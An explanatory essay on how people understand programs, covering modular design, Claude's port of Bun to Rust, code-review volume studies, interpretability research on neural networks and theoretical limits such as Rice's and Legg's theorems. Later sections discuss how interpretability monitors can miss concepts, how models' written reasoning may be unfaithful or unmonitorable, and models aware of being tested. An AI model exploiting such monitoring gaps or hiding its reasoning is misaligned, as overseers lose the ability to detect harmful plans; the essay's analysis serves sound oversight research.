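Programmers divide a large program into modules, name them and describe what each one does, so nobody has to read the whole program from beginning to end. Someone who writes `sort(names)` needs to know that the result is the same names in alphabetical order, but not which sorting method the module uses. The name lets them treat what may be hundreds of lines as a single chunk.

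The division has to be a good one, as David Parnas argued in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). He compared two designs for a program that makes an index from lines of text. In one, each module carried out a step of the processing. All of them depended on how the computer stored the lines, so changing the storage format would have meant changing every module. In the other design, one module handled storage and hid the format from the rest, so a programmer could change the format without changing the other modules.

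Hiding details also reduces the number of connections that people have to think about. Bun had 1,448 files in its original programming language, which make about a million possible pairs. If files affect one another only through a few documented functions, a programmer who changes one file can ignore most of these pairs. Trained neural networks generally come without such boundaries or descriptions, so people who study them have to find the parts first.

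But a programmer who relies on a module's description trusts that it covers everything that matters. The shop's discount and delivery rules could sit in separate modules with accurate descriptions, "takes 10 per cent off for members" and "adds £6 to totals under £50", and members could still be overcharged because neither description gives the order of the rules. Somebody also has to decide where a change belongs. Naur discusses a study of a commercial system with 500 programmers, which tracked how far changes stayed within modules. The study did not discuss what the programmers knew, but it mentioned decisions that they had implemented "in the wrong block". Naur took this as an indirect admission that the programmers needed a theory of the whole system.

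### When AI writes the code

In May 2026, Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was describing his employer's product, but he explained the process in detail.

He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide. Then, for each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version, two others working separately from the writer were told to find reasons the code would fail, and another made the corrections. At peak, about 64 copies ran at once and produced 1,300 lines a minute. A person reviewing 200 lines an hour would need six and a half hours to review one minute of this output. The final change added 1,009,272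 lines, which would take about 5,000 hours to review at that rate, far more than the 264 hours in 11 days.

Sumner therefore mostly reviewed the process. He checked that the reviewing copies caught differences between the old code and the new and enforced the guide. He also read "a lot of the code" himself with the two versions side by side, but doesn't say how much. When he found a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions that produced it instead of correcting each case by hand. Before merging the new version, he required it to pass Bun's entire test suite, which makes more than a million checks.

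By July, Sumner knew of 19 bugs that the rewrite had introduced, all since fixed, and 128 older bugs that it had fixed. The new code was also in use in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Simon Willison (2026) searched his installed copy and found the names of 563 Rust files and a version number that Bun had not yet officially released.

Sumner argues that anyone who understands the original Zig code also understands the translation, because it keeps the same structure. This fits Naur's view, since the team that had the theory of the old program was still there and could recognise its design in the new one. But most of the 19 faults came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, one line added a file to a list and checked the result. In Zig the whole line always ran. The Rust equivalent worked when developers tested it in a debug build,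 but it is left out of the version that users receive, so the file was never added to the list.

Another fault came from the interaction between coloured text and clickable links. Bun's code uses tags such as `<r>` to control the colour of text. The Zig version converted these tags before inserting the name of a software package, but the Rust version inserted the name first. The name was a clickable link, and the code for such a link ends in a backslash, which then came directly before the next `<r>`. The tag converter treated the backslash and the tag together as a special case and printed the "r", so the package oxfmt appeared on screen as "oxfmtr". To predict this, a reader would have to know how links end, how the converter handles backslashes and whether the program inserts names before it converts tags.

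The port shows that a team can replace a large program without any one person carefully reading all of it, at least if the team already has a working original and thorough tests. The tests only check the program's behaviour in particular cases, so the port doesn't show how well the team understands the result.

Most programmers who use AI are not translating a finished program, so their reviewers have no original to compare with the new code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the main version. The company roughly reached the target after ten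 months, by which time it labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored.

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle on average, and the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so reading everything as carefully as before would have taken roughly three and a half times as long. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

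Reviewers do not seem to have singled out AI-written code for less attention. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, those labelled as AI were about as likely as others to get a human review and drew about 9 per cent more comments. The problem was apparently the total volume. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in public code from 224 organisations, where comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for AI pull requests, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor.

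Other projects review much less. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that 79 per cent of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

These percentages don't reliably measure understanding, because a reviewer may study a change for an hour and approve it without comment, or comment only on a spelling mistake. The quality of the company's code did not visibly collapse, since the share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems, and they leave open how much a person must understand before code ships. To find out what the developers understood, somebody would have to ask them to predict a change's effects before making it, much as Naur's compiler authors did when they saw at once what was wrong with the other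 group's patches.

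## How much of a trained neural network has been understood?

A trained neural network has none of the names and module descriptions that help people understand ordinary code. Its designers chose how many layers it has and how they connect, but they did not design any layer to recognise French.

*Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Amodei's April 2025 claim that people's lack of understanding of their own AI systems is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Weizenbaum would have disputed this, but people could at least read each line of the programs he complained about, whereas they learn almost nothing from reading a single weight in a neural network, such as −0.0317.

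### Superposition

A network's units are the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. A single unit often takes part in many unrelated features, so people cannot give many of the units a single label each, as Samuel did with his 38 features. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of unit values.

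Suppose a network has only two units but has to keep track of whether a text mentions a dog, a tax or a violin. It can give each of them a pair of numbers, which point in three directions a third of a turn apart:

```
dog    = ( 1.00,  0.00)
tax    = (-0.50,  0.87)
violin = (-0.50, -0.87)
```

A later part of the network detects a tax by multiplying each unit's value by the matching number for tax and adding the results. If the text mentions only a tax, the total is about 1. The same calculation with the numbers for dog or violin gives about −0.5, and the network can treat anything negative as absent. But if the text mentions all three, the values cancel to (0, 0) and the network can't detect any of them, so the scheme works only if the three rarely occur together. Anyone who studied the first unit alone would find that it rises for dogs and falls for taxes and violins, and would struggle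 to say what it represents.

Large networks have thousands of units, which leaves room for a much larger number of directions that barely interfere with one another. Superposition is still a hypothesis about these networks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes it as the view that a model's activity at any moment is a sum of a few features from a very long list. If that is right, people have to identify the features on that list before they can interpret a network.

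### A network that adds

Researchers have worked out most of what one small network learned. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add modulo 113, as described in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The network had roughly 226,000 weights and trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

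The network quickly memorised the pairs it was trained on but still got most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on pairs it had never seen rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*. The network must have found a general method that nobody had given it.

The method places the numbers around a circle. On one of the circles the network used, adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113 of a turn. The number 100 is 1,400/113 of a turn from 0, which is 12 full turns and 44/113 of another. The number 50 ends up 22/113 of the way round. Adding the two positions gives 66/113, which is where 37 lies. The network never has to subtract 113, because 113 steps always make a whole number of turns.

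The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, which are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on the circle. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

```
cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x × cos y + cos x × sin y
```

For 100 and 50, the first line is −0.77 × 0.34 − 0.64 × 0.94 = −0.86, which is the cosine for 37. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The score is 1 if they coincide and lower otherwise.

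One circle is not enough, because 45 lies only 1/113 of a turn from 37 on this one and scores almost as well. The network used five circles with different step sizes and added up the scores. If all five counted equally, the scores for 37 and 45 would be:

| Step size (113ths of a turn) | Score for 37 | Score for 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
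| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 |

Someone hoping to find circles in 226,000 numbers could easily see them where there are none, so Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation in several ways. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, across every pair of inputs and every possible answer. When they replaced the network's scores with this formula, the error on unseen pairs fell by about 80 per cent, which suggests that most of what the formula left out was noise.

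For 433 of the 512 units in the network's middle layer, a short formula using sines and cosines from a single circle explained more than 85 per cent of the unit's behaviour. Replacing all 433 with their formulas increased the error by only 3 per cent and caused no extra wrong answers. But removing the ten directions that carried the sines and cosines of the five circles made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

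These experiments test the highest grade of understanding, because the researchers could predict what a change to the network would do and then make the change. Knowing the method also let Nanda and colleagues measure how well the network could do with only the five circles. They found that it started building the circular method after about 1,400 passes. The test scores did not show this, because accuracy on new pairs jumped only after about 9,400 passes, when the network lost its memorised answers. The training procedure penalised large weights, which favoured the circular method because it needed smaller ones. Without this penalty or a similar one, the networks' accuracy on new pairs never jumped.

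The explanation is not quite complete, because 79 of the middle units did not fit a single-circle formula as well. Nanda and colleagues also stressed that the analysis took a lot of manual work, though a programmer can write what the network does in one line.

### The same task, a different method

Another network that adds equally well may use a different method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They gave the name Clock to the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, and discovered a second method, which they called the Pizza.

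The Pizza method can be shown on an ordinary clock face, which adds modulo 12. The method takes the point halfway between the two numbers being added. For 1 and 3, and also for 12 and 4, that point lies towards 2 o'clock from the centre. For 7 and 9, it lies in the opposite direction, towards 8 o'clock. All three pairs add up to 4 on a clock, and their halfway points lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest the point, like finding the right pair of opposite pizza slices.

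This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the one for 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The scores for a possible answer c show the difference between the methods, where w is the angle of one step:

```
Clock:  cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza:  |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))
```

The extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of a circle, so Zhong and colleagues could look for it in a network's output. When they isolated single circles in one network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. Using several circles compensated for the Pizza method's weakness when a and b are near opposite sides of one circle. The network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

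The method a network learned depended on details of its design. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input contributes. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which the other layers compute easily. Networks switched fairly sharply from the Clock to the Pizza as attention was reduced. Both methods can reach perfect accuracy, so nobody could tell which one a network was using from its correct answers alone.

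Many networks used neither method. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in clean circles, and among networks with two to four layers the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues did not analyse these, leaving them for later work. Even for addition, then, understanding how one network works does not mean understanding similar networks.

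This variety may be more orderly than it first appeared. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks use the same abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, in which several partial clues together determine a number. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar repeating features and trigonometry in a network that generates pictures of the answers.

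Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed much messier because they appeared to use nearly every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent mess to how researchers analyzed the networks. They had looked for patterns that repeat when you add to a number, but should have looked for patterns that repeat when you multiply it. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers therefore only requires adding their exponents, and the network does this addition on circles. It had looked opaque because researchers were using the wrong mathematics, so this kind of opacity can be removed.

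### Features and attribution graphs in language models

Nobody can describe in one line what a language model does, so researchers cannot look for a known answer inside it. One approach is to look for the many features that the superposition hypothesis predicts. Researchers train a second network, often called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the language model's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The dictionary starts random, and training adjusts it until the sums come close to the original activity. Then people or other programs try to name each entry by examining the texts that activate it most strongly.

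Attribution graphs are meant to show how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features does not explain. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, quotes Anthropic's description of them as a way to trace the "chain of intermediate steps" between a particular prompt and the response. Researchers run the model on one prompt and note which features are active. They then calculate how much each feature contributed to the later ones, and draw the largest contributions as arrows that lead to the output.

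Suppose someone asks a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and a feature for spiders is active with a strength of 1.6. A feature for webs has a strength of 2 and a connection of 0.5 to the spider feature, so it contributes 1. A feature for animals, with a strength of 1 and a connection of 0.4, contributes 0.4. That leaves 0.2 of the spider feature's strength unexplained. These numbers are invented, but in a real graph such a remainder can come from unlabeled activity that the dictionary failed to reproduce.

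The arrows also leave out part of the computation. To make the contributions simple enough to add up, researchers hold the model's attention fixed as it was on that prompt, so the graph doesn't show why the model attended to "webs". Each graph applies to only one prompt, so another question about spiders needs another graph. Graphs for different prompts can still have a lot in common. Willison mentions that Claude 3.5 Haiku used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

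Anthropic's researchers estimated in 2025 that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found this share hard to quantify, and the examples they published came from the successes. Even a satisfying graph covers only the main steps behind one response, so the estimate does not mean that they understood a quarter of the model.

### Words that a model has not said

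Gurnee and colleagues started from a narrower question, which was what a model is in a position to put into words. They studied several of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activity there affects the model's final layer, at the current word and later ones, and averaged this effect over 1,000 texts. Leaving out a step that rescales the numbers, the lens then works like this:

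```
word scores = W × J × h
```

Here h is the activity at some layer, J is the average effect of that layer on the last one, and W is the model's own set of weights for turning the last layer into scores for words. The few words with the highest scores are those that the activity tends to make the model say at some point. Averaging picks out activity that could lead to a word in many contexts, even if the model doesn't say that word in this one.

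They gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens gave the word "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the activity unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed an unspoken step like this, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

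The direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the researchers would have swapped the answers without meaning to. To check this, they also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the animals worked at earlier layers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it computes the number of legs.

The network could also use the same word direction to answer different questions. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Swaps were less reliable across a wider set of topics, working in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Countries were easy to swap, unlike number words.

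The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, the neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues found that the word directions play a similar role in the model, but they take no position on whether the model has experiences.

Most of the model's activity lies outside the word directions. Typically about 25 of these were active at a time, and they never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in activity at a layer. In one experiment, the researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered French when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, which illustrates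 what the rest of its activity can do.

The small share of the network's activity that people can read as words is disproportionately important for tasks that need several steps, but much routine work does not depend on it. Suppressing the ten most active word directions at each position, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected simpler tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text or answering multiple-choice questions.

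Researchers who know that "spider" is active also know much less about the model than Nanda and colleagues knew about their adding network. A list of words does not explain how the model arrived at "spider", how it turns "spider" into 8, or which words belong together. The lens can only name concepts that correspond to a single token, which is a word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection", a trick in which hidden text gives a model new instructions, appears as two separate entries. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers cannot make sense of some later ones.

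Anthropic studied its own models but invited outside comments. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, written with colleagues, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. They suspect that fewer than 25 separate ideas are active, because several words may describe one thing. Nanda, who now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model.

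### Is full reverse engineering possible?

Nanda no longer expects anyone to understand a large language model as fully as he understood a small network trained on modular addition. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He blames the models' internal complexity and messiness, and sees no realistic way to understand them well enough to give robust guarantees about their behaviour. Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, summarises a more modest goal, which is to identify 90 per cent of the concepts a model is using 90 per cent of the time and rely on other methods to fill the gaps.

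His team therefore changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers choose a concrete task that stands in for a real safety problem. They should try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and develop more complicated ones only if these fail. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's attempts to deal with a Claude model's awareness that it was being tested. In those attempts, steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activity, worked better than more complex methods.

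*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this standard favours the wrong research. Looking inside a model takes a lot of work, so if people judge it only by whether it beats easier methods on a task, the research that survives will be whatever improved the score, even if nobody understands the model better. The paper argues that researchers have to choose between understanding the model and improving the metric. Some researchers at OpenAI have continued with the more ambitious programme, and others in the field are glad that the companies are trying different approaches.

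The experiments on arithmetic support both sides. The multiplying networks looked messy until somebody found the right mathematics, so the mess Nanda sees in language models could have a simpler description that nobody has found. But experts worked hard to decode networks whose task they already understood completely, and most of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained fit neither of the two methods they could explain. The evidence so far favours Nanda's forecast for large models, though it does not prove that full understanding is impossible.

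Whether a partial explanation of a network is enough depends on what people want it for. It can be enough to show that something is present. If a lens gives "fake" while a model reads some search results, and removing the direction for that word changes what the model does, then people have learned something about the model even if they understand nothing else about it. Showing that something is absent is much harder, because it could be in the part of the network that nobody can read.

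Nanda's 90 per cent goal would be very useful if the gaps were random. If a monitor misses any given concept one time in five, and a harmful plan needs that concept at ten separate moments, the chance of missing it every time is about one in ten million. But the gaps may well be systematic, in which case a monitor could miss the concept all ten times. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a concept without a one-token name may never show up clearly in their lens, and that a harmful habit could become so well practised that it bypasses the word directions, as fluent Spanish did.

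### Using one model to explain another

A model may have far more features than people could examine by hand, so researchers use other models to help. In the simplest method, a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and suggests a label. In a more ambitious method, the natural-language autoencoder, one network describes some of the model's activity in ordinary sentences, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Both networks are trained to make the reconstruction close to the original.

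These methods let people explain far more of a model than they could unaided. Sentences can also express what a list of single words can't, for example that the model represents the user as lying about their age. But Gurnee and colleagues point out that such descriptions take more resources to produce than lens readings and are more prone to confabulation, in which the explainer writes something plausible that has no basis in the activity. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to which part of the description.

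A good reconstruction is only limited evidence that the description is right. It shows that the text carries information about the activity, but the two networks could have learned to use some phrases in a way a human reader would misunderstand. People who rely on the description to understand one learned program are also trusting another that they do not understand.

Researchers can avoid some of this by testing the explanations. If the explanation is that the model is thinking of a spider, they can predict that replacing the spider with an ant will change the answer to 6, and then try it. People can understand this test even though the explanation may come from an opaque network. But testing doesn't scale as easily, because somebody has to choose a revealing test for each explanation, and a description like "the model is being cautious" doesn't lead to such a clear prediction.

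### Reading a model's written reasoning

Asking the model to explain itself would be much easier. Many language models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer, and anyone who knows the language can try to read it. This gives people a useful view of the reasoning only if the text is legible, meaning that a reader can follow it, and faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that actually produced the answer.

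An explanation can be easy to follow without being faithful to what the network did. Dehaene and Naccache cite 2025 work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who looked inside a language model while it added numbers. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the result, its account had little to do with what had happened inside it. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the way people invent reasons for their own choices. If Nanda's network had also been trained to talk, it might have given a clear but unfaithful explanation, such as that it carried the one.

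Models can also take steps that they never write down. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, although the model wrote only the answer. In other tests, words such as "fake" were active inside the model but did not appear in its output.

But written reasoning can help a model compute its answer. Gurnee and colleagues also gave Sonnet 4.5 a set of school mathematics problems while suppressing its word directions. Suppression hurt its performance much less when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer at once. They infer that the model used the written steps to store results it would otherwise have had to keep in its internal activity. When a model depends on written steps in this way, they are part of the computation rather than an explanation made up afterwards, so people have more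 reason to trust them on problems the model cannot solve without them.

Even the ability to monitor AI through its chain of thought may not last. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than an earlier model.

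Changes in design could mean that models write out less of their reasoning. A looped transformer runs its activity through the same layers several times, so it can do more work before writing a word. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026), several experts worry less about the first model to use this technique than about companies that might take it so far that people cannot read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

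## Are there proven limits to understanding a program?

Nanda's doubts about fully understanding a language model come from years of trying. Such experience can mislead, because the multiplying networks also looked impossible to understand until somebody tried the right mathematics. A theorem would be better evidence, since it would also cover methods nobody has thought of yet. Several theorems limit what anyone can find out about programs, but most concern all possible programs or the hardest ones, while people usually want to understand one particular program.

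### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose such a program existed, called H. It could be used to write another program, D, which reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, D runs for ever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D.

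In 1953, the logician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. For any such property, no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

Tripling a number is such a property. Suppose somebody claims to have a checker that can tell whether any program triples its input. Anyone who wants to know whether some program P stops on the input 7 can then write this:

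```
read x
run P on 7 and ignore the result
print 3 × x
```

If P stops on 7, the new program triples its input. If P runs for ever, the new program never reaches its third line and never triples anything. We could therefore use the checker to find out whether P stops on 7, and the same method would work for every other program and input. Turing proved that no such method exists. Changing the new program's last line extends the proof to other properties.

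The theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, but people can still analyse particular programs. For example, anyone can see that the one-weight network triples its input. A checker can also avoid the problem by leaving some cases undecided. The compiler for Rust, the language Bun now uses, normally rejects code it cannot verify as memory-safe, even though some of that code is harmless.

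Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a typical neural network on its own, because the network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops. If it also accepts only finitely many inputs, somebody could in principle settle any question about its behaviour by trying them all. This is easy for the network that adds modulo 113, which has only 12,769 possible inputs. But there are more than 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 words in a vocabulary of 50,000, so nobody will ever try them all on a language model. The obstacle there is the amount of computation, which Rice's theorem is not about. The theorem becomes relevant if the network runs in a loop with unlimited memory that it can read and write.

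The theorem also covers only behaviour. The Clock and Pizza algorithms give the same answers, so the theorem doesn't apply to the question of which one a network uses.

### Chaitin's theorem

Some programs may be beyond us because they have no description short enough to understand. The usual measure of how briefly an object can be described is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million digits alternating between 0 and 1 have a low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator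 between the languages.

To show that an object's complexity is low, it is enough to produce a short program that outputs it. Gregory Chaitin proved in the early 1970s that it is nearly always impossible to show that an object's complexity is high. For any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, there is a constant c such that the system cannot prove, of any specific object, that its complexity is greater than c. All but finitely many objects have a complexity greater than c, so nearly all statements of this form are true but cannot be proved in the system.

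To see why, imagine a 5,000-bit program that goes through every possible proof in order until it finds one that some string has a complexity above 10,000 bits, then prints that string. If it found such a proof, the proof's conclusion would be false, because a 5,000-bit program would have printed the string. So either the system proves something false or the search never ends.

If anything, Chaitin's theorem makes it harder to prove that something is beyond understanding. A large network may have no short description, but no one can prove within a given formal system that the network's shortest description is longer than that system's constant. The theorem doesn't show that complex things are hard to understand.

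Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. A list of coin flips has about the highest complexity possible for its length, but it contains nothing to explain. AlphaZero has more than 20 million weights, but they have a fairly short description. If somebody can repeat the training run exactly, they can reproduce every weight from the training code, the rules of chess and the starting value of the random number generator. People wrote nearly all of that description, but it does not explain why the program prefers one move to another.

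### Legg's theorem

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, applied these ideas to learning. He asked whether a simple program could learn to predict everything that isn't too complicated.

Legg considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor is a program that looks at the digits so far and always guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data, so his results hold no matter how fast the computer is.

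For any predictor, he constructed a sequence that it never gets right. Let the predictor make its first guess and write down the other digit. Show it that digit, let it guess again, write down the opposite, and carry on in this way. A predictor that starts with 0 and afterwards repeats the last digit it saw fares like this:

| Step | Guess | Actual digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
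| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

The predictor never learns the sequence 1010..., though a child could continue it. A predictor that guesses 0 for the first two digits, and then repeats the digit from two places back, learns 1010... after a single mistake. But the sequence that makes all its guesses wrong, 11001100..., is not much more complicated.

A program can generate a predictor's opposite sequence by running the predictor and flipping each guess, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. Suppose the extra instructions take 100 bits and the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 bits. It cannot learn its own opposite sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above 10,000 bits, and the predictor must have a complexity above 9,900. In general, a predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity n must itself have a complexity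 of about n or more.

Adding randomness doesn't help much. Legg pointed out that if the predictor gives probabilities instead of guesses, a program can always choose the digit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had used a similar argument in 1963. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of learning from experience, and showed that no computable method can detect every computable pattern. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 approach, which gives weight to every computable hypothesis, does detect them all, but no computer can carry it out exactly.

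Legg then proved a result like Chaitin's. If a formal system can express claims such as "this predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n" and proves only true ones, then beyond some value of n it cannot prove that claim about any specific predictor. Otherwise a short program could search through the proofs and print the first predictor proven to learn every sequence up to a complexity of, say, a million bits. That predictor would have a short description, but Legg had already shown that any such predictor must be complex.

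He estimated that for reasonable choices of system this limit is only around 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, similarly saw no hope for a practical learning algorithm that could learn any computable data.

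Legg's theorem applies only to predictors that can learn every sequence up to some complexity, including sequences designed to defeat them. A system can be very useful without doing this, so the theorem doesn't show that AI systems must become harder to understand as they get better. Legg pointed out that even a predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in endless 0s, however complex its beginning. Sterkenburg calls it a basic lesson of machine learning that every learning method relies on assumptions that suit some circumstances and fail in others.

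A predictor that is complex in Legg's sense may be easy to explain. Legg described one that learns everything up to complexity n and is barely more complex than it has to be. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side, finds one whose output matches the digits so far, and predicts that program's next digit. Some of the programs get stuck, and Turing's result means there is no general way to tell which. So Legg also gave the predictor the number of programs that go on printing forever. Once that many programs have printed enough digits, the predictor can stop waiting for the rest.

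Writing down this count takes about n bits, which is nearly all of the predictor's complexity. The previous paragraph describes the rest. People fully understand how the predictor uses the count, and they can prove that the right count makes it work. But for large n, they cannot calculate the count or prove which one is right.

### A simple predictor that is too slow to run

More encouragingly, Legg's paper also proves that a single short program can learn every sequence whose digits do not take too long to compute. After seeing n digits, the program runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, keeps those whose output matches so far, and uses the first of these to predict the next digit. It eventually learns any sequence for which some program produces the nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps.

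Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin replied in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* that the short predictor covers every sequence that could actually occur. He cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations in its history. When n is above 400, 2ⁿ is larger than that. So if Lloyd's estimate is roughly right, no physical process has ever produced a sequence that takes too much computation for the short predictor to handle, and an elegant universal predictor does exist for our universe.

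But nobody can run the predictor, as Hibbard acknowledged. After 50 digits, it has to run about 2⁵¹ programs for 2⁵¹ steps each, or about 5 × 10³⁰ steps. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would take about 160,000 years to predict the next digit. After 400 digits, the number of steps would far exceed Lloyd's figure for the whole history of the universe.

Hibbard left open whether a predictor could be fast enough to run and still learn every sequence that the universe can produce. Legg's opposite sequence gives a reason to doubt it. Anyone who can run a copy of a predictor can produce its opposite sequence almost as fast as the predictor runs, because flipping each predicted digit takes almost no time.

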